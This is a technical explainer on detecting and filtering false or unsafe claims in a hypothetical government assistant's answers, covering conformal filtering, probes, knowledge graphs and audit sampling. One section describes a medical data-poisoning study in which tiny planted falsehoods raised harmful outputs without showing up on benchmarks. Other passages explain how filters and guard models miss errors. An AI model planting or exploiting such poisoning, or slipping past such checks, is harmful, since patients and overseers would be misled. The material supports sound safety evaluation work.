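The coal coke question also shows why a judge needs more labels than "true" and "false". Answering 25 instead of 24.8 is acceptable in conversation but wrong in a specification. The operator's policy could allow rounding for the distance to an office but not for a fee.

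### Agreement among repeated answers

If there is no source to check a claim against, the filter can send the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Suppose it sends the question "When did Lis join the passport office?" ten times. If four answers are 2012, three are 2015 and three are other years, the claim "2012" scores 0.4. The filter has to compare meanings instead of wording, so that "in 2012" and "fourteen years ago" count as the same answer.

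Checking whether a model's answers to the same question agree requires no documents or access to the model's activations, so it works with a model behind a company's API. But generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. The model must also choose its words with some randomness. Without it, the answers will usually be identical, and even a guess will get a perfect score.

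A false claim passes the test if the model repeats it consistently. If all ten answers give 2012, the claim scores 1.0 and the filter keeps it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. It finds that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but just as many self-consistent ones, or more.

Agreement tests can miss a larger share of a model's errors even when the model makes fewer of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small model makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones in every 1,000 claims. An agreement test can catch at most the 30 inconsistent errors, a recall of 75%. If a larger model makes 10 of each, the test can catch at most 10 of 20, or 50%.

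The filter can miss outdated claims, which are likely to be consistent across answers because the model may have learned them from many documents. It can also delete true claims. If only one obscure interview mentions Lis's Ukrainian, the model may include it in two answers out of ten, and the filter will remove it.

### Probes of the model's activations

Developers can also train a probe like Anthropic's on statements that people or a tested checker have labelled true or false, so that it can estimate whether a claim is false. The probe can score a claim while the model is still writing, before a search could begin.

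To use a probe, the operator needs access to the model's activations and enough labelled examples. The probe's score also comes with no supporting evidence. A staff member can check the year by reading the page that contradicts "2012", but can't work out the right year from a probe score of 0.8.

A probe may work well when the model's activations for a guess differ from those for a well-learned fact. It is less likely to work when the model has learned a falsehood thoroughly, because the activations may then closely resemble those for a true statement. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested four types of detector, and all did much worse on self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples.

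The paper proposes a probe that also uses the activations of a second language model. Self-consistent errors often differ between models, so the second model may respond differently to a claim that the first one repeats every time. The probe significantly improved detection on three families of models. However, it cannot replace evidence, because two models trained on the same outdated page can share the same error.

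The four methods would treat Lis's biography differently. All of them should keep the true claim about her degree, although an agreement test or a probe could remove even that by mistake.

| Method | Joined in 2012 (false) | Speaks Ukrainian (true, not in the staff page) | Deputy director (outdated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment against the staff page | Catches it | Wrongly flags it | Misses it |
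| Search and a judging model | Catches it if the search finds the staff page | Keeps it if the search finds the interview | Catches it if the search finds the announcement |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Catches it only if the answers differ | May wrongly flag it | Probably misses it |
| Probe of activations | Catches it only if it looks unlike a learned fact | May wrongly flag it | Probably misses it |

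### A medical filter built on a knowledge graph

Evidence from outside the model matters most when the falsehood was in the training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) deliberately added falsehoods to training data and then tested a filter against them. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

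*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. The misinformation made up only 0.001% of the data, but harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have detected the poisoning.

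Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed's research articles and abstracts, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Training on mostly scientific medical text evidently didn't protect the models from data poisoning. The supplement also shows that names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in the data. A few planted articles could therefore make up a large part of what a model learns about one drug.

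Alber and colleagues screened language models' responses using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between medical concepts. A graph might store "metformin", "treats" and "type 2 diabetes" as one linked entry. The filter converts a statement from a response into the same form and looks for a match in the graph. A language model's output is partly random, but the relationships in the graph are fixed, so text planted in the model's training data can't change them.

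The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 of 85.7%. These two figures also give the precision:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

For every 1,000 harmful items, the filter would catch 919, miss 81 and wrongly flag about 226 acceptable ones. This is a good result for a test in which harmful content was presumably common. If half of the test items were harmful, the false positive rate would be about 23%. If the filter kept that rate where only 1% of items were harmful, about one flag in 25 would be correct.

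A filter that checks statements against a knowledge graph can confirm only the relationships the graph contains. A true statement about a newly approved drug has no match until somebody adds the drug, so a filter that treats a missing entry as an error will delete the statement.

A knowledge graph suits short, stable facts better than medical advice that depends on the patient, because a simple relationship leaves out much of what matters in such advice. "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes" would match the graph even if the next words gave ten times the right dose. Checking the dose, the patient's age, other medicines and exceptions such as pregnancy requires further entries in the graph or a different method.

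### Fact checks for the hypothetical assistant

Many of the assistant's most important facts are short and stable. The operator could keep its own small graph, with an entry for each fee, deadline and office. Every entry should have a start date and, if there is one, an end date, so that the filter can distinguish outdated fees from current ones.

An entailment model could then check the remaining claims against the official pages the assistant retrieved. If the pages neither support nor contradict a claim, the system would search other official sources and use a judging model. Agreement tests add little here, because the operator has documents to check against and the model would probably repeat the outdated facts the operator worries about in every response.

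At four claims per response, the assistant's million monthly responses contain 4 million claims. Waibl and colleagues give a price of $0.95 per 1,000 checks for GPT-5.2, so judging every claim would cost about $3,800 a month. If only 17% needed a judge, as in the example with 1,000 claims, the cost would be about $650. The real figures would be higher because the judge also has to process the evidence, and searches cost extra.

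Staff would have to keep the graph current, but they usually know about changes in advance. If a passport fee rises on 1 January, they can enter the new amount and its start date in December, and the filter will begin using it on 1 January.

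## Deleting claims to meet a stated error rate

In the example of Ewa Lis's biography, the filter deleted every claim with a support score below 0.5. That threshold was arbitrary, and an operator who uses it can't say how many responses will still contain a false claim. In conformal filtering, the operator first picks an acceptable error rate, such as 5% of responses, and then uses labelled examples to calculate a threshold that meets it.

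Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They adapted conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that gives a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. A vaguer statement is like a larger set of answers. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" allows for more birthplaces than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so it is more likely to be true. Deleting claims makes a response vaguer in the same way.

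### Calculating the threshold

The operator needs a calibration set of *n* questions, with the model's response to each and a true or false label on every claim. The calculation has five steps:

1. Score every claim with the detector that the filter will use.
2. For each question, find the highest score of any false claim. This is the lowest threshold above which every claim in the response is true. If the response has no false claims, the value is minus infinity, because nothing needs deleting.
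3. Sort the *n* values from lowest to highest.
4. Take the value at position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *α* is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. In new responses, delete every claim whose score does not exceed that value.

Suppose staff have labelled the responses to nine questions, and the sorted values are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
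|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of a false claim | None false | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

For an error rate of 20%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.71. The filter therefore deletes every claim that scores 0.71 or less. In the calibration set, this would remove all the false claims from eight responses and leave at least one false claim in the ninth.

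For an error rate of 5%, 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth value, so the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes every claim.

Eighteen examples are too few for an error rate of 5%, because 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 rounds up to 19, and the set has no 19th value. With 19 examples, 20 × 0.95 is exactly 19, so the operator can use the last value. In general, the smallest possible calibration set has 1/*α* − 1 examples, rounded up, which is 9 for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. At the minimum size, the threshold is the highest score of any false claim in the set, so the filter may delete nearly everything if staff wrongly label one high-scoring true claim as false.

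The method works because, if a new question is of the same kind as the nine in the calibration set, its value is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. A false claim gets through only if the new value is higher than the eighth calibration value, and the chance that it ranks ninth or tenth is 2 in 10.

### What the guarantee covers

A new response has a guaranteed probability of at least 1 − *α* of containing no false claims. This guarantee applies to whole responses, so it doesn't limit the number of false claims in responses that do contain them.

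The probability is an average over new questions like those in the calibration set, and over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. The rate for any one set can be higher or lower. With nine examples and a target of 80%, its standard deviation across sets is about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, this falls to about 1.3 points. The guarantee also doesn't hold for each topic separately, so a filter that meets its target overall may miss it on a topic such as building permits.

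In the guarantee, "false" means whatever the people who labelled the calibration claims took it to mean. At the threshold of 0.71, the filter would keep the outdated job title in Lis's biography. If staff labelled the calibration claims by checking them against equally outdated pages, they would have marked errors like this one as true. The guarantee would then cover only agreement with those pages. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in earlier labels by crowd workers that they labelled 50 examples from each of three datasets themselves.

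An empty response also counts as correct, because it contains no false claims. This seemed a minor problem in 2024, when Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4's biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80% while keeping about half of the claims.

### An error rate the assistant already meets

Suppose 1% of the hypothetical assistant's responses contain a false claim, and the operator asks for an error rate of 5%. In a calibration set of 999 responses, about 989 would have no false claims and a value of minus infinity. The value at position 950 would therefore be minus infinity, and the filter would delete nothing. This is correct because the assistant's error rate is already below 5%.

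The operator gains nothing unless the target error rate is below 1%. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples, and with that many, the highest-scoring false claim alone would set the threshold. With 9,999 examples, the threshold would be the tenth-highest value among about 100 responses with false claims, so a single mistake would affect it less. Staff would need about 333 hours to label those examples at two minutes per response. Even if the filter met the target exactly, 1,000 responses a month would still contain a false claim.

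Conformal filtering makes more sense for questions that the assistant often gets wrong. If 20% of its answers about combining several benefits contained a false claim, a target of 5% would be a real improvement, and a few hundred labelled answers might be enough for calibration. They would have to come from questions about combining benefits, because the guarantee doesn't carry over from easier questions.

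### How much of the answer is left

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much less useful the method makes responses. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model relevant documents before it answers. The paper uses three datasets: FActScore, which asks for biographies of 601 people; MATH, which contains competition problems; and Natural Questions, which contains real search queries. The models received reference text for every question, so a failed search usually can't explain an empty answer.

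A filter can get a perfect score on the usual measure, the share of responses without a false claim, by deleting everything. Suppose a filter empties 70 of 100 responses, and 24 of the other 30 contain only true claims. The filter scores 94%, because empty responses count as having no false claims. Chen and colleagues also report the share of responses that are not empty, which is 30% in this example, and the share of those without a false claim, which is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

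A response can also be true but useless, for example if it names the appeal form and leaves out the deadline. Chen and colleagues measure sufficient correctness, the share of responses with enough correct information to answer the question. A conditional version counts only the responses that were sufficient before filtering, which separates failures caused by the filter from those caused by the model. If 60 of 100 responses were sufficient before filtering and 15 of those remain sufficient afterward, the conditional figure is 25%.

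At strict targets, every scoring method that Chen and colleagues compared on the biographies kept only a small share of the true claims, and many answers were left empty. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports similar losses with newer technology. Rehman and Yeh tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in a system where the model decides whether to search again before answering. The table gives their results for a target of 95%.

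| Model | Questions | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

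On Natural Questions, about 65 of every 100 unfiltered answers from GPT-6 Luna were fully supported, and 35 contained an unsupported claim. After filtering, 83 were empty, 15 were fully supported and 2 contained an unsupported claim. Empty answers count as successes, so the success rate is 98%. The guarantee doesn't apply to non-empty answers alone, and about one in nine of those contained an unsupported claim, which is twice the stated error rate.

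Better calibration and scoring might reduce these losses. Rehman and Yeh used only 30 calibration examples at a time, so a target of 95% put the threshold at the highest value in the set. Their score also measures how closely a claim resembles the retrieved text, not whether the text supports it, so "Lis joined in 2012" can score well when the text says "Lis joined in 2015". Each model judged whether its own claims were supported, so the 89% to 96% in the last column may be too high or too low.

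A month earlier, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) had tested GPT-4o-mini and the same Llama model with a fixed search procedure. At the same target, the filter kept 4% to 31% of claims and left at least one claim in 10% to 51% of answers. The two sets of results suggest that a newer model doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and usefulness.

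### When the calibration examples don't match

The ranking argument fails if new responses differ from those in the calibration set. Chen and colleagues first tested this by calibrating the filter on Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 examples, then using it on responses from small open models such as Qwen3-4B. The share of responses without a false claim could fall below the target, especially at strict levels, and the drop was largest on the maths problems.

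Some entailment scores still met the target error rate with Qwen3-4B, but they did so by deleting many more true claims. They also behaved differently with other models, so an operator needs new calibration examples after retraining or replacing the model.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods. A language model wrote the falsehoods and kept only those it judged it might have produced itself. The share of responses without a false claim fell sharply as the number of falsehoods rose.

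The researchers then added falsehoods to the calibration set as well. When falsehoods had replaced 25% of the true claims in the test set, replacing 10% in the calibration set was not enough to meet the target. Replacing 25% was enough, but it left far more answers empty. The scores evidently couldn't separate plausible falsehoods from true claims, so a threshold high enough to remove the falsehoods also removed true claims.

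This is a harsh test, since a model is unlikely to suddenly start getting a quarter of its true claims wrong, but a change in the facts can have a similar effect. If the passport fee rises on 1 January and the source pages still list the old fee, every answer that quotes it becomes false that day. The claims keep their high scores, so a threshold calculated in December will let them through.

### Cheaper scores

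The guarantee holds with any scoring method, even one that assigns random numbers, but a poor method makes the filter delete more true claims to meet the target. Much of the later research is therefore on improving the scores.

Chen and colleagues found that, on the biographies, small entailment models rated claims as well as language models did, or better. Larger language models weren't consistently better at this than smaller ones. An operator who does use a language model can get better ratings by asking for a number instead of yes or no, and by averaging several replies.

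Chen and colleagues write that DeBERTa, a small entailment model, is over 100 times more efficient than gpt-oss-20b. This claim is too strong, because their own estimates of the arithmetic operations needed to process 2,000 tokens show a much smaller difference.

| Model | Operations | Compared with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 4.9 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 1.6 × 10¹² | 3 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.44 × 10¹³ | 29 times |
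| Qwen3-8B | 3.28 × 10¹³ | 67 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 306 times |

Only DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 100 times as many operations, and it wasn't one of the two language models in that comparison. Averaging five replies from gpt-oss-20b could raise its multiple to about 147, but the estimates cover a single reply. A 29-fold reduction in operations is still a good reason for the hypothetical operator to try an entailment model first.

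### Training the score to keep more true claims

An operator can combine several scores and learn how much weight to give each. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) did this in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. With a target of 90% on medical questions, their combined score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for a score based on agreement among repeated answers.

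A threshold either keeps a claim or deletes it, so a tiny change in the weights usually alters no decisions. This makes training difficult because there is no way to tell whether the change was an improvement. Cherian and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth curve during training, so that a claim just below the threshold counts as partly kept. The guarantee still holds because, in use, the filter goes back to the sharp cut-off and its threshold is set using examples kept out of training.

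*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) extends the idea to chains of reasoning. It builds on *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), whose filter keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. At targets above 90%, the earlier filter's hand-designed score removed up to 60% of the true claims. The new paper's trained score kept up to 141% more true claims on 202 maths problems and up to 61% more on FELM, a mixed set of 710 problems. These are best-case gains, and the tests don't include short factual answers like those a government assistant gives.

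The rule about dependent steps would stop the filter from keeping "so your deadline is 12 May" after deleting the decision date used to calculate it. But the filter could still delete an exception, such as the shorter appeal limit for building permits, and keep the general limit, because the general limit doesn't depend on the exception.

### A different threshold for different questions

A single threshold can be too lenient for some topics and too strict for others. Cherian and colleagues found that the original method's error rate on biographies was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views, who probably appear less in the training data. A guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions, so researchers instead provide guarantees for groups of questions, or use thresholds that adapt without a separate guarantee.

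The simplest approach is to calibrate each group separately. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, which presents a filter called MACI. Each group needs enough examples of its own, so an assistant with ten topics and a target of 95% would need at least 190 calibration examples in total, and preferably many more.

MACI also changes how the filter scores a response. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and MACI takes a weighted average of their estimates. It then sorts the claims from most to least likely and multiplies the averages one by one. If the averages are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.80, the filter keeps the first three claims. MACI sometimes keeps one more claim at random so that it doesn't overshoot the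 target. The product reflects how likely it is that all the kept claims are true, whereas the original method sets its threshold from one false claim per response.

The next table shows the share of claims that three methods kept on a set of medical questions. All three met their targets on average.

| Target | One threshold for all questions | Cherian and colleagues' adaptive threshold | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
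| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

With one threshold and a target of 80%, only 73% of responses in the group at highest risk of false claims contained none. MACI reached 80% in that group. Its advantage in claims kept is harder to judge because the original method kept only 2%, which looks unusually low. Cherian and colleagues' simplest score kept 24% at the same target on the same collection of questions, although with a different calibration method.

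Calibrating groups separately requires the operator to define them in advance. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. A small neural network takes a numerical summary of the question and predicts the threshold that question is likely to need. The filter divides each claim's score by that prediction, then compares the result with a single calibrated threshold.

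The target was for 80% of Gemma 3 12B's responses to contain no false claims after filtering. With a single threshold, the share was 65% for responses about artworks and 88% for those about films. The adaptive method brought these to 81% and 80%. Across eight topics, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. The formal guarantee still holds only on average over all questions. The researchers also needed 300 responses per topic to train, calibrate and test the method.

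Cherian and colleagues also let the target vary. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a target of 90% would have removed nearly the whole answer. Their filter kept almost all of it and lowered the stated probability that it contained no false claims to 63%. Reporting the lower probability is honest, but it doesn't help a resident much when they have to meet a deadline. The hypothetical assistant could use the probability internally and show a link to the official page whenever the probability fell below a set level.

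*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) also adapts the threshold to the question, but it returns several complete answers instead of deleting claims. The set includes at least one correct answer at the chosen rate. A resident who asked about an appeal might receive both "7 days" and "14 days", with no indication of which was right.

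Adapting to the question can also help when residents start asking different questions. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easy medical questions and tested it on hard ones. With a target of 80%, the share of responses without a false claim fell to between 65% and 77% in the three risk groups. They then resampled the calibration set to favour examples that resembled the new questions. This brought the shares to between 75% and 84%, although one group fell from 77% to 75%. Resampling needs no new labels, but it can't correct for a new passport fee, because the old labels would still mark the old fee as true.

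## Measuring how often the filter is wrong

A threshold that worked on calibration examples may not work on live traffic, so the operator has to measure the filter's errors on live traffic too. False alarms are easy to find because they are all among the flagged responses, but misses are scattered among hundreds of thousands of unflagged responses that nobody had reason to read.

### Precision when the target is rare

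Three numbers determine a filter's precision: the prevalence *π*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*.

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The top line is the share of all responses that the filter flags correctly. The bottom line adds the share that it flags wrongly.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant's personal data filter has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and that 0.1% of the assistant's million monthly responses contain personal data the filter should mask. This share is lower than the 1% used earlier because that figure covered everything in the policy.

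| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains target content | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,975 | 994,025 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 980 / 5,975, or about 16%, so roughly five flags in six are wrong. Perfect recall would raise it only to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 28%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be right.

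If 1% of responses contained personal data, the same filter would have a precision of 66%. Retraining the language model can therefore lower a filter's precision by making the target content rarer.

Measuring a filter's precision, the share of its flags that are right, takes little work. Reviewers read a random sample of flags and count how many are right. If 66 of 400 are right, precision is 16.5%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 20%. At two minutes per flag, reviewing all 400 takes about 13 hours.

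### Looking for the misses

To find misses, reviewers have to read responses that the filter passed. If a share *p* of those responses are misses, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if reviewers check *n* responses and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

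The table shows what the assistant's operator could conclude from an audit that found nothing.

| Unflagged responses checked | Staff hours | Upper limit on misses per million | Lowest recall consistent with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| 150,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 98% |

A filter could be missing half of the personal data even if an operator reads 3,000 responses and finds nothing wrong.

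If a filter's actual miss rate is 20 per million, even 150,000 checks will probably not prove that the rate is no higher than that. Reviewers would expect to find three misses, and finding exactly three would put the upper limit at about 52 per million. The actual rate has to be well below the target of 20 per million for the audit to have a reasonable chance of success.

### Sampling near the threshold

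Misses often have scores just below the threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by concentrating on high-scoring responses that the filter let through. Reviewers who do this need to correct for it when they calculate the miss rate.

Suppose 16 of the 20 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged responses with the highest scores, and the other 4 are among the remaining 984,000. Staff check all 10,000 and a random 38,000 of the rest. They count each miss they find in the high-scoring group once and each miss they find among the rest 26 times, because they checked only about one in 26 of the rest.

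Without these weights, 16 misses in 48,000 checks would give an estimated rate of 333 per million, about 17 times the true rate. With the weights, most audits would find no misses among the rest and estimate a total of 16. About one in seven audits would find a miss there, and their estimate would usually be 42. Over many audits, the estimates average 20, with a standard error of 10. A purely random sample would need about 166,000 checks to be as precise.

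This reduces the reviewing needed to estimate the number of misses, but not the reviewing needed to show that misses are rare. If staff find no misses in their sample of the 38,000 lower-scoring responses, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 78 misses in that group. A filter can give a very low score to personal data in a format that is new to it, and only a large random sample can rule out many such cases.

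Pinterest uses score-based sampling every day to estimate how often people see prohibited content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item this sampling weight:

weight = views × (score^*γ* + *ε*)

A higher *γ* makes the sample favour high-scoring items more strongly. The small constant *ε* gives every item some chance of selection, because the estimate cannot correct for items that could never be sampled. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection. With *γ* set to 1, Pinterest's samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

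Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1. When *γ* is too high, a few low-scoring items with very large weights can dominate the result.

The scores may also be poor guides to where the errors are. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) found that sampling by score did slightly worse than random sampling on a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels. When they first divided the data into groups and sampled by score within each group, random sampling would have needed about 1.65 times as many labels to match the result. But on a set of handwritten digits, grouping made sampling by score less efficient. The lowest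 error rate in their datasets was 0.44%, about 220 times the assistant's 20 misses per million, so the gains may not carry over.

A language model can do most of the reading. At GPT-5.2's price in the BELLS-O comparison, 150,000 checks would cost about $140, while staff would need 5,000 hours to do them. The model's mistakes then affect the measurement.

### When the labels are wrong

Suppose the labelling model wrongly reports a miss in one acceptable response out of 1,000. In 150,000 unflagged responses with 3 real misses, it would report about 150 false ones. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to adjust for this:

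true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* and *f* are the labelling model's recall and false positive rate. If the model found all 3 real misses, the measured rate would be 153 / 150,000, or 0.102%. With *f* at 0.1%, the formula gives the right answer of 20 per million. But if the operator had estimated *f* as 0.09%, the formula would give 120 per million.

Having a person read all 153 reported misses is safer and takes about five hours. This removes the labelling model's false alarms but doesn't reveal the misses it failed to flag. Staff can estimate how many there are by planting known misses in the sample and counting how many the model flags.

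Published test sets contain wrong labels too. De Bourcy and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review the Privacy Filter's apparent false alarms on PII-Masking-300k in context, and it judged about 10,000 spans to be real personal data without a label. Excluding these spans raised the filter's measured precision from 0.940 to 0.968, so nearly half of its apparent false alarms were label errors.

Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, although by the rule of three up to 3% could be wrong. The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to judge labelled items that the filter had missed. Reviewers agreed with only 85% of those judgements, so the researchers did not change the labels.

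That was a sensible precaution, but the review covered only the places where the filter and the label disagreed. Suppose a text contains 1,000 names and the dataset labels 900 of them. The filter finds 880 of the labelled names and 60 of the unlabelled ones, and wrongly flags 20 other words.

| Labels used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 91.7% | 97.8% |
| Labels corrected where the filter disagreed | 97.9% | 97.9% |
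| Fully correct labels | 97.9% | 94.0% |

The review never reaches the 40 names that both the dataset and the filter missed, so recall still looks four points too high.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a prompt filter, relied much more heavily on this kind of correction. Its developers reviewed 1,420 of the filter's failures against their own policy and judged 51.5% of them to be label errors, including 77% of the apparent misses. One of these was "Tell me a joke about men", which the benchmark labels as harmful. The corrections lowered the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

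The developers call the corrected figures conservative, but this is doubtful. If the benchmark labels harmless jokes as harmful, some of the filter's apparent successes are probably false alarms, and nobody reviewed those. A fairer review would randomly sample all items, including those where the filter and the benchmark agree, and hide the filter's decision and the benchmark's label from the reviewers.

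### Running several filters together

Operators often run several filters and act if any of them flags a response. Content that should be caught then gets through only if every filter misses it. If two filters each miss 2% of such content and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.04%.

Different filters tend to miss the same things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of texts relate, including whether one follows from the other, which is much like checking claims against a source, as some filters do. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The study counted the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer, so a few of the 51 may be debatable.

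Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The next table applies that correlation to two copies of the assistant's filter design, each with 98% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. The correlation comes from a different task, so the last row is only an illustration.

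| Design | Misses a month | False alarms a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 20 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Two filters, independent errors | 0.4 | 9,965 | 9% |
| Two filters, correlated errors | 8 | 8,022 | 11% |

When the filters' errors are correlated, the second filter catches 12 more responses and adds about 3,000 false alarms, or roughly 250 for each extra catch. Adding it might be worthwhile for access keys, but probably not for job titles.

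False positives also add up when filters look for different things, even though none of the filters catches what the others miss. If the operator ran a separate filter for each of the nine rows in its policy, each with an independent false positive rate of 0.5%, the filters together would wrongly flag about 4.4% of acceptable responses.

A majority vote produces fewer false alarms but doesn't correct errors the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

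*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An operator would probably gain more from combining different kinds of check, such as a pattern, a directory and a trained detector, than from adding another language model. The audit will also undercount the filter's misses if the labelling model misses the same content.

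### Who bears the errors

A filter with an overall recall of 98% can still work much better for some groups than for others. Suppose a filter should catch 1,000 responses, of which 900 contain common names and 100 contain uncommon ones. It catches 891 of the responses with common names (99%) and 89 of those with uncommon names (89%). Uncommon names appear in a tenth of the 1,000 responses but in 11 of the 20 that the filter misses.

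De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the Privacy Filter may miss names that are uncommon or follow regional conventions, though they don't report how often. In one of their synthetic tests, recall was 0.931 for Portuguese and 0.801 for Hausa. A general language model may not catch the names the filter misses. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) shows that such models can also fail on ambiguous names, so they could fail on a name like "Rose Hill".

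Differences between languages can be much larger. These are the results for the smaller HaloGuard model, which checks prompts.

| Language group | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% |

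Speakers of Indic and Southeast Asian languages get far more false alarms and less protection than English speakers. The developers blame a shortage of harmful examples in the training data. These made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the filter did almost as well on Chinese, Japanese and Korean as on English, even though harmful examples made up only 25.4% of the data for those languages.

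Local rules cause further errors. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) tested guard models in 13 language settings, none of them Polish, on content that each region's rules allow or forbid. Qwen3Guard 8B detected 3% of the harmful responses, compared with 95.8% in BELLS-O. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which received the relevant rule with each response, detected 44%. The responses were deliberately borderline, and people agreed with the benchmark's labels only 81.6% of the time, so language explains at most part of the drop.

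An average for each language can also hide failures on particular questions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) hypothesizes that some failures affect a specific prompt in a specific language. The assistant's operator could look for these by running the same responses through the filter in every supported language.

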